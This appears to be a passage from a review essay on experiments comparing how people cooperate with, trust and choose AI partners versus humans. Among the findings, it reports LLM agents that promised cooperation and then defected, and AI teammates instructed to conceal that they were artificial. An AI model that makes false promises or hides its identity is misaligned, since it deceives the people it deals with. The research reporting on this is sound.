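All three types of agent usually persuaded people to agree to cooperate, and the fair agents succeeded most often. Graders trained in game theory read the messages and judged that the players had agreed to cooperate in 87.5% of encounters with fair agents. The reported effect sizes imply about 80% with each of the other agents and between humans. Even the selfish agents declared an intention to cooperate 99.4% of the time, but they often defected. Cooperative agents kept their word. Fair agents occasionally broke theirs, and their written reasoning suggests they did so mainly to avoid a risk or an unequal outcome.

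People often broke these agreements as well. They did so least often with other people, followed by fair agents, cooperative agents and finally selfish agents. The effect sizes imply that people broke agreements with fair agents at most about 12 percentage points more often than with humans, and with cooperative agents at most about 23 points more often than with humans.

Overall cooperation was similar with humans and fair agents, but people made more agreements with fair agents and kept a smaller share of them. This is the best sign in the experiment that some of the machine penalty remained after the partners talked. The same pattern appeared when Wang and colleagues withheld the partner's identity, and in that comparison both groups came from the same city. However, their tests treat each person's ten choices as independent, which makes the differences look more certain than they are.

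The students trusted the cooperative agents most but cheated them anyway. On a scale from −3 to 3, they rated these agents' trustworthiness at 2.4, compared with 1.5 for fair agents and −0.6 for human partners. This fits the evidence that people exploit an AI they expect to cooperate.

The students also considered the cooperative agents less intelligent than the others. Among people who played with agents, those who rated their partners as more intelligent tended to cooperate more, while trustworthiness made no clear difference once the researchers controlled for the other ratings. Perhaps people respect a partner more when they can't exploit it. But they gave these ratings after playing, so exploiting an agent ten times may have led them to rate it as less intelligent.

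### Whether fair agents create a norm

Wang and colleagues' explanation is that fair agents made cooperation seem normal. After the games, students could earn a bonus by guessing how often other participants in their group had cooperated. Students who had played fair agents guessed higher than those who had played humans (d = 0.65), and students who guessed higher also cooperated more. Guesses were split in the group that had played cooperative agents, with some students expecting others to reciprocate cooperation and some expecting them to exploit it.

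The guesses are not quite comparable, though, because people who had played ten other participants had seen how participants behaved, while those who had played ten agents had seen only the agents and may have assumed that other students were as cooperative as the agents. People also tend to assume that others act as they do, so their own cooperation may explain their guesses rather than the reverse.

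Across the three types of agent, people cooperated most with those that occasionally broke promises. The fitted curve peaks at about 18% of promises broken, where the odds of human cooperation are roughly 27% higher than with an agent that breaks none. But the agents that never broke promises were mostly the cooperative ones, and those that sometimes did were mostly the fair ones. The two types also had different instructions and wrote different messages. The experiment did not vary promise-breaking by itself, and Wang and colleagues describe the relationship as a correlation, so the result does not justify building an AI that occasionally lies.

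### What withholding the label changed

When Wang and colleagues withheld the partner's identity, their conclusions about fair and selfish agents still held, but the penalty for always cooperating fell from 17 points to 6. Whether the 6-point penalty is significant depends on the test.

The two versions differ by almost 11 points, or roughly two standard errors. This could mean that people are more willing to exploit a generous partner once they are told it is a machine. Students in the withheld version usually guessed correctly that the agents were not human, so suspecting this may affect people less than being told it, much as Dvorak and colleagues' players gave an unknown partner the benefit of the doubt. The gap could also reflect differences between the students, because those who met the unlabelled cooperative agents were in Taiyuan and those who met the labelled ones were in Kunming.

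### One chat with GPT-5.2

Anwar and Georgalos studied conversation in repeated prisoner's dilemmas. Each of their 234 participants played seven games of uncertain length, with a new human partner or a freshly reset AI each time, and always knew whether they were facing a person or an AI. One group could chat with the AI for three minutes before the first round of each game, a second for two minutes before every round, and a third not at all. A fourth group chatted with another person for 40 seconds before every round.

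| Partner | Chat | Cooperation, first rounds | Cooperation, all rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | None | 58% | 49% |
| GPT-5.2 | Before the first round | 92% | 84% |
| GPT-5.2 | Before every round | 89% | 85% |
| Human | Before every round | 83% | 76% |

A single chat raised cooperation with the AI by 35 percentage points, and further chats added less than one point. Since the AI cooperated in the first round of nearly every game in all three conditions, the increase in people's first-round cooperation must have come from the conversation.

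Anwar and Georgalos modelled their experiment on one by Dvorak and Fehrler (2024), who paired people with each other and found that chatting before every round raised cooperation by another 11 points. Anwar and Georgalos suggest that people need to talk again to repair cooperation after someone defects, and that there is little to repair with an AI that rarely defects first. Repeated chat may also have helped in the earlier experiment because players saw the wrong move one time in ten, so they had misunderstandings to clear up even when nobody had meant to defect.

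With chat before every round, participants cooperated 8.4 points more with the AI than with a human (p = 0.051). In the last three games, the difference was 3 points and far from statistically significant. The safest reading is that people cooperated with the AI at least about as much as with a person.

Location complicates this comparison too. The people who chatted with the AI were in Lancaster, while those who played it in silence and those who played other people were in Birmingham. A difference between two groups of British students is unlikely to explain a 35-point effect, but it could easily explain part of an 8-point one. The conversations also differed, since people typed a median of two words to each other, whereas the AI wrote at length about payoffs and rules.

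### Which strategies people used

Two people can cooperate equally often and still follow different rules. One might cooperate whatever happens, while another plays tit-for-tat, cooperating at first and then copying the partner's last move. Anwar and Georgalos estimated how common each rule was by checking how well it predicted every participant's choices.

The method allows for participants' mistakes. If people depart from their rule in 10% of rounds, a rule that correctly predicts n of a participant's 30 choices has a likelihood of 0.9ⁿ × 0.1³⁰⁻ⁿ. Each wrong prediction divides that likelihood by nine. The method then finds the mix of rules that best accounts for the whole group's choices.

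| Estimated share of participants | AI, no chat | AI, one chat | AI, chat every round | Human, chat every round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 40% | 2% | 6% | 5% |
| Always cooperate | 6% | 14% | 40% | 15% |
| Tit-for-tat | 9% | 8% | 0% | 40% |
| Grim trigger | 40% | 56% | 12% | 28% |
| Other conditional rules | 5% | 20% | 42% | 12% |

Anwar and Georgalos found that permanent defection almost disappeared once people could talk. When people could chat before every round, the most common strategy was tit-for-tat with a human partner and unconditional cooperation with the AI.

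That overstates the second half of the finding, because by the paper's own estimates, more than half of the people who chatted with the AI before every round still used a rule that responds to defection. The drop in tit-for-tat is statistically significant (p = 0.001), but the rise in unconditional cooperation is not (p = 0.06).

The data also provide little evidence of how people would have responded if the AI had defected. As long as nobody defects, unconditional cooperation, tit-for-tat and grim trigger all produce the same moves. They can differ only in rounds that follow a defection, which made up 16% of rounds with the chatting AI and 28% with a human. Someone who seems to cooperate unconditionally with GPT-5.2 may therefore just never have had a reason to retaliate.

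### Whose promises and threats?

Anwar and Georgalos also report that players kept promises to cooperate in 94% to 98% of cases but carried out threats to punish in only 50%. They take this to mean that people feel bound by promises even when they make them to a machine.

The researchers' detailed counts show that these figures mostly describe GPT-5.2. When chat was available before every round, people made only about 14 of the 558 statements that contained a threat. At least 94 of the 108 threats that the researchers could check against a later defection must have come from the AI. The AI also made most of the conditional promises. In the same condition, people stated only 26 identifiable rules that the researchers could check, and they followed 22 of them.

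People asked the AI about its strategy and discussed payoffs with it more often than they did with a human, but 27% of their statements to the AI contained a commitment, compared with 45% of their statements to another person. The conversations with the AI may have worked mainly because people learned what it would do and had little need to commit themselves.

People could learn strategies from GPT-5.2's statements. Before the first round, 98% of those statements set out a rule for the whole game, most often tit-for-tat, and 96% contained a threat to punish defection. Only 21% of people's statements at that stage set out such a rule.

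### Two kinds of cooperative AI

The two experiments' results seem to conflict, but their AIs played differently. Wang and colleagues' students exploited an AI that always cooperated, while Anwar and Georgalos's participants cooperated readily with GPT-5.2, which hardly ever defected first. Tit-for-tat best describes GPT-5.2's play in every condition, and when people defected in the silent games, it nearly always retaliated, for 2.4 rounds on average.

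In Wang and colleagues' simulations without messages, the cooperative GPT-4 agents, by contrast, cooperated in 95% of rounds even with a program that always defected. The fair agents cooperated in 96% of rounds with a program that always cooperated and in only 41% with one that always defected. GPT-5.2 was more like the fair agents than the cooperative ones.

The structure of the games matters even more. Someone who defects once against a tit-for-tat player and then returns to cooperating gains 7 points, but if the game continues, they earn nothing in the next round instead of 30. The game continues with probability 0.8, so the expected loss is 0.8 × 30 = 24 points, and defecting leaves them 17 points worse off on average. Cooperating with GPT-5.2 was therefore in people's own interest, so their cooperation is little evidence of whether they were willing to treat an AI fairly.

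In Wang and colleagues' games, students never met the same partner twice, so no agent could retaliate against a student who cheated it. Defecting always earned more, by 10 points against a cooperator and 30 against a defector. Cooperating therefore required some goodwill, which people seem to have withheld from the agents that cooperated with everyone. It is harder to explain why fair agents received more goodwill, because they could not punish anyone either, and their occasional defections meant that people gave up more points by cooperating with them.

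GPT-5.2 punished defection in the repeated game, but 40% of the participants who played it without talking still appear to have defected as a rule. They could have learned from its moves that cooperating would earn them more, and cooperation did rise somewhat over the seven games. Participants who could talk to it learned this from a short conversation at the start. This is what one would expect if talk works by changing expectations, since a selfish player needs to be only 27% sure that the partner will reward cooperation and punish defection for cooperating to be the better choice.

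### Does talk remove the penalty?

To establish that conversation removes the machine penalty, an experiment has to show a penalty when the partners are silent and none when they can talk. This requires four groups, because human and AI partners must each be tested with and without conversation. Anwar and Georgalos had no silent human pairs, so they can't say whether people would have cooperated less with the silent AI than with a silent person. Wang and colleagues' students also played ten rounds without messages, but the published comparison covers only the rounds with messages.

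In *People are highly cooperative with large language models* (Niszczota, Grzegorczyk and Pastukhov, 2025), 192 people played a one-shot prisoner's dilemma with a human or a language model, and half of them could communicate with their partner first. Communication raised cooperation with both kinds of partner by a similar proportion, but people still cooperated roughly 10 to 15 percentage points less with language models than with humans.

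This is compatible with the other two experiments because their AI partners were more dependable than their human ones. In Anwar and Georgalos's games with chat before every round, both players cooperated in 83% of rounds when one of them was the AI, compared with 69% when both were people. The students in Wang and colleagues' experiment rated the fair agents as far more trustworthy than human partners. If people treated machines and humans alike, one might expect them to cooperate more with the fair agents, but they cooperated about as much or slightly less. Participants may have been less willing to cooperate with a machine, which would have offset the extra cooperation that the agents' reliability encouraged.

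A cleaner test would keep the partner's words and behaviour the same and change only what people believe about it. Cominelli, Feri and colleagues came close in *Promises and trust in human–robot interaction* (2021), using a trust game with 162 participants at the University of Pisa. The partner was either a realistic humanoid robot, a box with a light and a loudspeaker, or an actress in the robot's wig and clothes. All three delivered the same messages in the same woman's voice, and the actress had to keep her face still.

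Participants could take €5 and leave the partner with €5, or trust the partner. A trusted partner could keep €14 and leave the participant nothing, or take €10 and roll a die that gave the participant €12 unless it came up one. Trusting therefore earned participants at least €5 on average if the partner was at least 50% likely to roll. Before deciding, some participants heard a promise such as "I will roll the dice", and others heard only something like "Good luck!"

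| Partner | Trusted after an empty message | Trusted after a promise |
|---|---|---|
| Robot | 76% | 84% |
| Box | 74% | 79% |
| Actress | 54% | 68% |

The promise had no significant effect with any of the three partners. Participants trusted the actress least, possibly because an expressionless person reading out set phrases is more unsettling than a machine doing the same.

Cominelli and colleagues nevertheless conclude that a robot's promise increases trust among people who see the robot as very human-like. In that subgroup, 11 of 13 people trusted the robot after an empty message, and all 10 did after a promise. The difference comes from two people who did not trust the robot. If the promise had no effect, there would still be about a 31% chance that both were in the empty-message group. Participants also rated how human the robot seemed only after the game, so having trusted it may have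 made it seem more human.

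## Groups, shared norms and the choice of partner

In most of the experiments so far, one person dealt with one partner and could see what that partner did. In a group, members may learn only the combined result, not what the machine contributed. Other people may also watch how someone treats a machine and judge that person's character by it. When there are several possible partners, people can avoid a machine or seek it out.

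### When players see only the group's total

In a ten-round public goods game run by Mutzner and colleagues, labelling one of the four players an AI made no detectable difference to how much people contributed to a common pot. The researchers had predicted that people would contribute less if they believed one player was an AI. The labelled player was a program that contributed everything, contributed nothing or matched the group's average from the previous round. The 236 participants began by contributing about 40 to 50 tokens out of 100 and ended at 30 to 40, a typical decline for such games. They gave an estimated 0.4 tokens less per round when the program was labelled an AI, and the 90% confidence interval (3.75 tokens less to 2.95 more) lies within the 5-token bounds described earlier.

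However, the estimate controls for what everyone contributed in the previous round. A label that reduced giving in one round would also reduce it in the next, because people partly repeat their own contribution and follow the others'. The model's coefficients imply that a lasting effect would grow to about 1.6 times its one-round size. The data therefore can't quite rule out a total reduction of about 6 tokens, though that would still be small.

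After the group game, participants played a one-shot prisoner's dilemma with a member of their group, and the label again made no difference. Under both labels, they thought people should contribute slightly more than the group did. Those who believed they had an AI in the group reported a little less pressure to do what the others expected, but this was the only significant result among eight such questions and could easily be due to chance.

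Mutzner and colleagues think the feedback may explain why the label didn't matter. After each round, participants saw the group's total and their own earnings, but not what each player had given, so they couldn't tell whether the AI or a person was responsible for a disappointing total. The AI's behaviour was also hard to notice because it was only one player in four. Participants contributed about as much when it gave everything as when it gave nothing, so it is not surprising that its label mattered little.

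The rules of the game suggest another explanation. Each contributed token costs the contributor a net 0.625 tokens and gives 0.375 tokens to the AI and to each of the other two people. A player who wants to withhold money from the AI therefore has to withhold twice as much from the other two people combined.

### Groups made up of supposed machines

The 2025 experiment by Makovi and colleagues helps distinguish these explanations because some participants believed that all three of their partners were machines. The 1,988 participants played in groups of four people, received 20 tokens a round and got back 0.4 tokens for each one they contributed. In the baseline version, they saw only the group's total, as in Mutzner and colleagues' game. They still contributed 2.4 to 4.0 fewer tokens (12% to 20% of the endowment) when they believed their partners were machines. Hiding individual contributions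 therefore does not by itself remove the machine penalty.

When the experimenters described only one or two of the partners as machines, people contributed as much as in groups they believed were entirely human. This comparison was exploratory, but it suggests that participants in Mutzner and colleagues' groups would have treated the AI worse if no other people had been present. If participants cared only about what other people earned, contributions should already have fallen with two supposed machines, since a contributor then loses 0.6 tokens to give one person 0.4. But the researchers analyzed the groups with one and two supposed machines together, which could hide such a fall.

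In another version, players saw what each partner had contributed, and the penalty was about the same size. Visibility could still matter, because a player who believes that all three partners are machines has no human to favour over them. A better test would show individual contributions in a mixed group. The closest evidence comes from the three-player bargaining game, in which people could choose how much to offer each opponent and offered less to the one labelled AI.

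### Rewards and punishments

Makovi and colleagues also let players in some groups reward or punish individual members after each round. Either action cost the player 4 units, in the same currency as the tokens. A reward added 12 units to the target's earnings, and a punishment took 12 away. The table shows how much less people contributed when they believed their partners were machines.

| What players could see and do | Gap in tokens, out of 20 (95% confidence interval) |
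|---|---|
| See the total only | 2.4 to 4.0 |
| See each contribution | 1.5 to 5.8 |
| See each contribution and reward | 2.2 to 5.9 |
| See each contribution and punish | 1.0 to 4.2 |
| See each contribution, reward and punish | −1.5 to 2.3 |

Rewards alone and punishments alone each raised contributions whether people believed their partners were humans or machines, so the gap remained. Makovi and colleagues conclude that the two tools together eliminate it. The interval for the gap with both tools includes zero, but also 2.3 tokens, which is nearly as large as the smallest gap compatible with the baseline results. Some of the narrowing may also have come from lower contributions in the groups with supposed humans. Compared with having only one tool, having both raised contributions by 1.8 tokens among people who believed they were playing with machines and lowered them by 1 token among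 people who believed they were playing with humans, although the decrease is not statistically significant.

Even if contributions were equal, players still rewarded supposed machines less often. When both tools were available, they used 46% of their opportunities to reward supposed humans but only 31% of their opportunities to reward supposed machines. That is about 36 fewer rewards per group over the 20 rounds. Each reward adds 8 units to the group's earnings, so the difference reduced earnings by 3.6 units per player per round. A contributed token adds 0.6 units, so the loss was the same as if every player had contributed 6 fewer tokens per round. By this measure, the remaining penalty for supposed machines was larger than the one in the baseline version.

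The researchers offer a tentative explanation for why the combination raised contributions, based on patterns they noticed only afterwards. When only rewards were available, people who had just received two or three from supposed machines tended to contribute less in the next round, as if testing how little they could give and still be rewarded. People with supposed human partners kept their contributions steady. This pattern disappeared when partners could also punish. The threat seems to have been enough, since players used only about 4% of their opportunities to punish supposed machines.

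### What onlookers conclude

How someone treats a machine can also affect how much other people trust them. *Trust within human-machine collectives depends on the perceived consensus about cooperative norms* (Makovi, Sargsyan and colleagues, 2023) reports five experiments on this with 7,917 people. In their game, a Helper decides whether to share money equally with a Beneficiary who has none. A Punisher sees the decision and can give up a quarter of their own money to take away half the money of a Helper who didn't share. A Trustor then sees how the Helper or the Punisher behaved and plays a trust game with that player. The Trustor is always a person, but a bot can take any of the other roles.

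To measure how much trust a Helper gains by sharing, the researchers took the percentage of their money that Trustors sent to Helpers who shared and subtracted the percentage they sent to Helpers who did not. They measured the trust gained by punishing the same way. The table gives the results for human Helpers and Punishers.

| | Beneficiary is a person | Beneficiary is a bot |
|---|---|---|
| Helpers who share | 86% | 59% |
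| Trust gained by sharing | 54 points | 36 points |
| Punishers who punish a Helper for not sharing | 48% | 27% |
| Trust gained by punishing | 21 points | 5 points |

People who shared with a bot received almost as much trust as those who shared with a person (63% against 68%, not a statistically significant difference). Sharing with a bot still raised trust less than sharing with a person did, mainly because Trustors were more lenient towards people who had kept the money from a bot. They sent these people 27% of their own money, compared with 14% for people who had kept it from a person. This leniency may be reasonable, because keeping money from a program may only show that a person sees no point in giving it away, whereas keeping it from someone who needs it is a sign of selfishness.

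The results suggest how a machine penalty could sustain itself. Helpers have less reason to share with a bot if sharing earns them less trust and refusing is less likely to be punished. Punishers have little reason to pay to punish someone if doing so hardly improves their own standing. The participants' explanations only partly fit this account. With a human Beneficiary, 47% of Helpers referred to moral principles, compared with 21% with a bot, but the share who wanted to impress the Trustor fell only from 35% to 30%. Helpers seem to have felt less moral obligation to share with a bot, regardless of what an onlooker might think of them.

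In the study by Makovi and colleagues, people who punished a bot for not sharing with a person gained 19 points of trust, about as much as the 21 points for punishing a human. The gain almost disappeared only when people punished another human on a bot's behalf. These results differ slightly from the paper's discussion, where Makovi and colleagues write that people gain less trust when they punish bots. Bots that acted as Punishers also gained 19 points, but bots that shared with a person gained 45, compared with 54 for human Helpers.

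The researchers anticipated the objection that giving money to a bot is an odd way to prove one's generosity. In their survey, mentioned earlier, most people thought machines have little need for money, but respondents gave an average rating of 65 out of 100 to the statement that bots behave as if they wanted money. The researchers suggest that people help bots mainly to show other people that they are trustworthy. Participants may instead have been thinking of the experimenters' budget, but only one of the 3,833 people whose explanations the researchers analysed mentioned the experimenters' welfare.

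### Whether people agree that bots deserve help

Makovi and colleagues argue that sharing with a bot earns less trust partly because people are unsure whether others think people should do it. Refusing to share looks bad only if there is an accepted rule against it. In a further experiment, 2,514 people in the Trustor's role estimated how many participants thought that Helpers should share, or that Punishers should punish, and they tended to guess too low. When their estimate was 10 percentage points higher, the trust gained by sharing was about 2.6 points larger, and the trust gained by punishing was about 1.1 points larger.

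These relationships are modest, and the causation could be reversed, since people who strongly approve of sharing may assume that others do too. The researchers therefore told Trustors how widespread the agreement was. In one experiment, they invited 458 earlier participants back after about a year and told them that 93% of people thought Helpers should share in their version of the game. The trust that bots gained by sharing with people rose from 44 to 55 points, but the researchers detected no effect for people who shared with bots. In a second experiment, with 2,077 participants, they told some that a majority thought Helpers should share. The trust that people gained by sharing with bots rose from 37 to 46 points, but the researchers detected no effect for bots that shared.

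The results of the two experiments therefore differ on who benefits, and both experiments have a weakness that makes the message look more effective. The researchers analysed only the participants who believed the message, 63% in the first experiment and 78% in the second. People who believe that most others approve of sharing with bots probably approve of it themselves, and would have rewarded it without being told. In the second experiment, the researchers compared these believers with everyone who had received no message. When they included the participants who doubted the message, the effect was no longer statistically significant. Believing that others approve may well matter, but there is little evidence that telling people so changes how they treat machines.

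### Competing to be chosen

People can also choose whether to deal with machines at all. Jiang and colleagues studied this choice in three experiments with 975 people. In each round, a selector had 10 points and met two candidates. The selector could ask both the same question and read their answers before giving the points to one candidate or keeping them. The chosen candidate received 30 points and decided how many to return. Each mixed group had five human selectors, five human candidates and five bots running on the language model GPT-4o. All players were anonymous and the pairings changed every round, so no candidate could build a personal reputation, and selectors could learn only how humans or bots behaved in general.

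The bots received the rules and a short personal description but no strategy. In the first experiment, where nobody told the participants about bots, the bots returned an average of 19.1 points and the human candidates 11.4. The bots were also easy to recognise in principle, because their messages averaged 120 characters and people's averaged 48. A selector who always picked the longer message would have chosen a bot in 95% of the rounds where one was available.

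Yet the bots gained no advantage, as selectors chose a human in 45% of rounds and a bot in 41%. They expected 12.8 points from the humans and 13.7 from the bots, so they slightly overestimated the humans and greatly underestimated the bots. In groups without bots, selectors' expectations were about right. Jiang, Brinkmann and colleagues report in *Miscalibrated trust hinders effective partner choices in human-AI collectives* that selectors in the mixed groups also began with accurate expectations of humans, but by the last round expected 13.7 points from them and received 9.7, so the human candidates were benefiting from the bots' generosity.

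After the experiment, 83% of participants in the mixed groups thought that at least one player had been a bot, but so did 55% of those in the all-human groups. Selectors could suspect that their group contained bots, but this was of little use if they couldn't tell which players were bots.

In the second experiment, the researchers told everyone that some candidates could be bots, and in half of the groups an icon showed which ones were. In the first two rounds with icons, selectors chose a human 53% of the time and a bot 36% of the time. Low expectations of the bots can't explain this, because selectors expected at least as much from them (13.7 points) as from the humans (12.1). In the second half of the game, selectors chose bots 54% of the time and humans 39%. Disclosure also helped the selectors. With icons, they earned 2.7 points a round less than the best available choice would have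 given them, compared with 3.9 points less without icons.

### How disclosure makes learning possible

At the end of each round, selectors saw how much both candidates had decided to return. To learn from this, they needed to know whether each result came from a human or a bot. Jiang and colleagues modelled this learning with the same type of rule as Tan and colleagues, but with separate estimates for humans and bots. In the model, selectors adjust their estimate for the kind of candidate they chose after each result, and they may also adjust the other estimate by mistake.

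Suppose a selector expects 13 points from any candidate and has a learning rate of 0.3. The selector first chooses a bot, which returns 19 points, and then a human, who returns 10. If the candidates are labelled, the estimate for bots rises to 13 + 0.3 × 6 = 14.8, and the estimate for humans falls to 13 − 0.3 × 3 = 12.1. After two rounds, bots look better by 2.7 points. Without labels, the selector has a single estimate for all candidates, which rises to 14.8 and then falls to 14.8 − 0.3 × 4.8, or about 13.4. The selector still has no reason to prefer either kind of candidate.

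The researchers found that when identities were hidden, disappointment with humans lowered selectors' expectations of bots, and pleasant surprises from bots raised their expectations of humans. The model with two estimates predicted selectors' beliefs better than a model with one, but only when the candidates carried icons. With icons, selectors also learned that bots returned what they had promised, while people tended to return less.

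The bots' consistency made the labels especially informative. In the first experiment, the standard deviation of returns within a round was about 3.4 points for bots and 6.5 for humans, so one experience with a bot was a fairly good guide to the next. Selectors also saw what the candidate they had rejected would have returned, which people often can't see outside the laboratory. Someone who avoids a company's chatbot never finds out how good its answers would have been, so an initial bias against machines could last much longer.

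Labels speed up this learning, but some of it happens without them. In the third experiment, which lasted 18 rounds instead of 10, selectors chose unlabelled bots more often than humans in the second half (50% against 41%). Their expectations were still less accurate than with icon labels, and as they chose humans less often, they kept their points more often instead of switching to bots.

The reversal doesn't necessarily mean that selectors stopped preferring humans. Selectors may value the points a human candidate keeps, but not the points a bot keeps. Suppose a selector values each point a human keeps at *a* times one of their own. Given the expectations from the opening rounds, choosing the human is worth 12.1 + 17.9*a* and choosing the bot is worth 13.7, so the selector should choose the human if *a* is above 0.09. In the last round of the second experiment, Jiang and colleagues found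 that selectors expected 13.4 points from humans and 18.2 from bots, which raises the threshold to 0.29. A selector whose *a* was between 0.09 and 0.29 would therefore switch to bots without caring any less about the human, because choosing a human now meant giving up more points.

Human candidates did little to compete with the bots. They didn't start writing like them, and in the second experiment they returned fewer points, which made up for being chosen less often. In the longer third experiment, returning less no longer protected their earnings. Jiang and colleagues point out that the human candidates also faced a cooperation problem among themselves, because one who returned more improved the reputation of them all but was the only one to give up points. Bots from competing companies would face the same problem. Once people have learned to trust the AI label, a bot built to keep as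 much as possible could benefit from the trust that other bots had built by returning more.

### Why the bias lasted in the 2019 experiment

Participants in the experiment by Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues cooperated less with a supposed bot through all 50 rounds, almost three times as many rounds as in Jiang and colleagues' longest game. One difference is that each participant had the same partner throughout, so those playing with a supposed bot had no human to compare it with. Jiang and colleagues' selectors often saw a human and a bot side by side, and the bot usually paid more.

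The two games also reward people for different things. A selector who learns that bots are generous earns more by choosing them, so self-interest is enough to overcome the initial bias. In a prisoner's dilemma, a player who learns that a bot cooperates reliably may also be tempted to exploit it. Experience can therefore lead people to choose machines more often without treating them any better. Jiang and colleagues' experiments couldn't test how people treat a bot that has trusted them, because every selector was human and no participant had to decide how much to return to a bot.

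## AI taken for human in teamwork, sales and fraud

An AI can join a conversation at work, on the telephone or in private messages without anyone saying that it is an AI. People who think it is human may treat it better than they would treat a known machine, as players often did in the games. But an AI also talks differently from most people, usually at greater length and with more patience. If people respond well to it, the cause may be how it talks, their belief that it is human, or both.

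### Undisclosed AI teammates

Yan, Han and colleagues (2025), in *The Social Blindspot in Human–AI Collaboration*, studied 905 people in 572 groups of three, who discussed a task by text for ten minutes. Some groups were entirely human, some had one AI member and some had two. Participants learned about the AIs only at the end of the study. Each group ranked items by their usefulness after a crash in a frozen wilderness, debated whom a self-driving car should save, or invented a film plot. Participants also did the task alone before and after the discussion, so the researchers could measure how much each person improved.

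The AI members were either supportive, encouraging the others and looking for agreement, or contrarian, questioning ideas and raising objections. All had neutral display names such as Kevin, made occasional typing errors and had instructions never to reveal that they were artificial.

Contrarian AIs lowered psychological safety, the feeling that you can speak up or make a mistake without the group holding it against you, by 0.67 standard deviations with one AI and 0.88 with two, relative to all-human groups. Supportive AIs had no clear effect on it. Raters who did not know which groups contained AIs scored discussions 0.59 standard deviations higher with one supportive AI and 0.86 lower with one contrarian AI. Team satisfaction also seemed lower with contrarian AIs, but the difference was not significant after the researchers corrected for multiple tests.

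Yan and colleagues present these as effects across all three tasks, which may be too broad. Their model allows every effect to vary by task, and coefficients from such a model normally describe a single reference task. The reported degrees of freedom, about 64, also fit the number of groups in one task much better than the number in all three.

The AIs did not generally help people perform better, except on the survival ranking. There, participants with one contrarian AI teammate improved more than those in all-human groups (by 0.85 standard deviations), as did those with two supportive AI teammates (by 0.62). Dissent can improve a group's thinking on problems that have a right answer. The AIs may also have been drawing on their training data, since the exercise is a classic and the data may have included expert rankings like the one the researchers used for scoring.

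### Spotting the AI

After the discussion, participants labelled each teammate as human, AI or "not sure". They recognised 30.8% of the AIs, but also took 27.6% of their human teammates for AIs. Both rates are needed to judge how well they could tell the two apart, because someone who suspects everybody will catch every AI.

Yan, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction*, examined these judgments more closely, using data from 786 people. Theirs is almost certainly a second analysis of the same experiment and not a replication, since the tasks, the figure of 905 participants and the ratings from a pilot study all match. They measured detection with a standard index,

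d′ = z(share of AIs called AI) − z(share of humans called AI),

where z converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve. In this sample the shares were 31.7% and 27.6%, so d′ is −0.48 + 0.60 = 0.12. Pure guessing gives zero, and the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.01 to 0.26. Even at the top of that range, a person who had to pick out the AI from one human and one AI would be right only about 57 times in 100.

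The conversations did contain clues. A statistical model that used features of the dialogue identified the AI in 95% of the groups that had exactly one, compared with 33% by chance. The AIs used a more varied vocabulary, a more positive tone and fewer small grammatical words such as "the" and "of". Participants relied on other signs, some of which were misleading. They tended to take quick replies as a sign of AI, but across the whole sample, slower replies indicated an AI once the model adjusted for the other clues. They also associated a conversational style with humans, although the AIs were more conversational. Selectors in the partner-choice experiments had likewise failed to use message length to recognise hidden bots.

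### Style and belief in the team experiment

The experiment can isolate the effect of an AI's style, because participants were not told that they had AI teammates, whether supportive or contrarian. Discussion quality differed by about 1.4 standard deviations between the two styles. The effect of believing that the AI is human remains untested, because the researchers did not vary what they told participants about their teammates. People might dismiss a contrarian they know to be a program, or care less about a program's encouragement.

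Yan and colleagues report that the main effects remained after they adjusted for how well each participant had told humans from AIs. This doesn't settle the matter, because their index measures accuracy, not belief. For a participant with one human and one AI teammate, the index is

(A + 0.5)/2 + (H + 0.5)/2 − 1,

where A is 1 if the participant recognised the AI and H is 1 if they recognised the human. Someone who took both teammates for humans scores 0.25 + 0.75 − 1 = 0. Someone who took both for AIs scores 0.75 + 0.25 − 1, which is also 0. People with opposite beliefs about the AI therefore get the same score.

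The trust ratings have a similar limitation. On a seven-point scale, Yan and colleagues found average trust of 5.57 for supportive AIs, 5.47 for humans and 4.87 for contrarian AIs. Participants' trust also tended to correlate with their guesses about identity. But they guessed after the discussion, and a person may decide that a teammate was a machine because they have just had an unpleasant argument.

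### Sales calls with and without disclosure

A field experiment from before large language models did vary disclosure. In *Machines vs. Humans*, Luo, Tong and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers to receive a highly structured sales call from a chatbot or a human worker. They were customers of a financial services company, according to *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Sales by Four Times*, a statement from the journal's publisher, INFORMS. Of the customers the chatbot called, some learned at the start that it was a chatbot, some after the conversation, some after they had bought something, and some not at all.

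Chatbots that did not identify themselves sold as much as proficient workers and four times as much as inexperienced ones. Telling customers before the conversation that they would be talking to a chatbot cut the purchase rate by more than 79.7%. Together, these figures imply that a chatbot identified in advance sold about 0.8 times as much as an inexperienced worker (0.2 × 4).

The experiment covers three of the four conditions in the crossed design, lacking only a person labelled as a machine. The undisclosed chatbot sold as much as the proficient workers, but far less once customers knew it was a chatbot, so its conduct does not explain the drop. Luo and colleagues found that these customers were curt, ended calls sooner and bought less because they thought the chatbot less knowledgeable and less empathetic. In the terms used for the games, their expectations fell. Willingness to exploit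 is barely relevant, since a customer who declines a financial product takes nothing from the caller.

The 80% drop is relative, so it can't be compared directly with the ten-point gap in the prisoner's dilemma with S++. If 10% of customers had bought from the undisclosed chatbot, for instance, about 2% would have bought from the disclosed one, a fall of eight points.

The drop was smaller when disclosure came later and among customers with previous experience of AI. However, late disclosure is a doubtful remedy because it comes too late for people to decide whether to have the conversation, the choice that the argument about consent was meant to protect.

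Disclosure had a much smaller effect in a later field experiment with a different kind of call. Xu, Dai and Yan (2025), in *Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design*, had a chatbot dispatcher telephone 11,000 drivers who used a truck-sharing platform. Disclosing the chatbot's identity at the beginning reduced the probability of a response by about 11%. Drivers may have been more tolerant because a dispatcher offers them work, whereas a sales caller wants their money. This was not a repeat of the sales experiment, so it can't show whether the 80% figure was too high or is now out of date.

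Xu and colleagues also had the chatbot use interjections and filler words, as Google Duplex did. Responses rose by more than 5.6%, conversations lasted about 25% longer and drivers were about 10% more likely to say they intended to take an order. Results still improved when the chatbot used these words and disclosed that it was a chatbot. Sounding human can therefore help even when it deceives no one, perhaps because the calls are more pleasant or easier to follow.

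Some customers would rather deal with a machine. The University of Notre Dame's Mendoza School of Business describes an experiment in which people imagined buying medicine from one of two online pharmacies, one with a human pharmacist and the other with a chatbot. More than 80% of those who imagined buying a diarrhoea treatment preferred the chatbot. A chatbot has an advantage in embarrassing purchases because it cannot judge the buyer, but only if the buyer knows it is a chatbot.

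### A simulated investment scam

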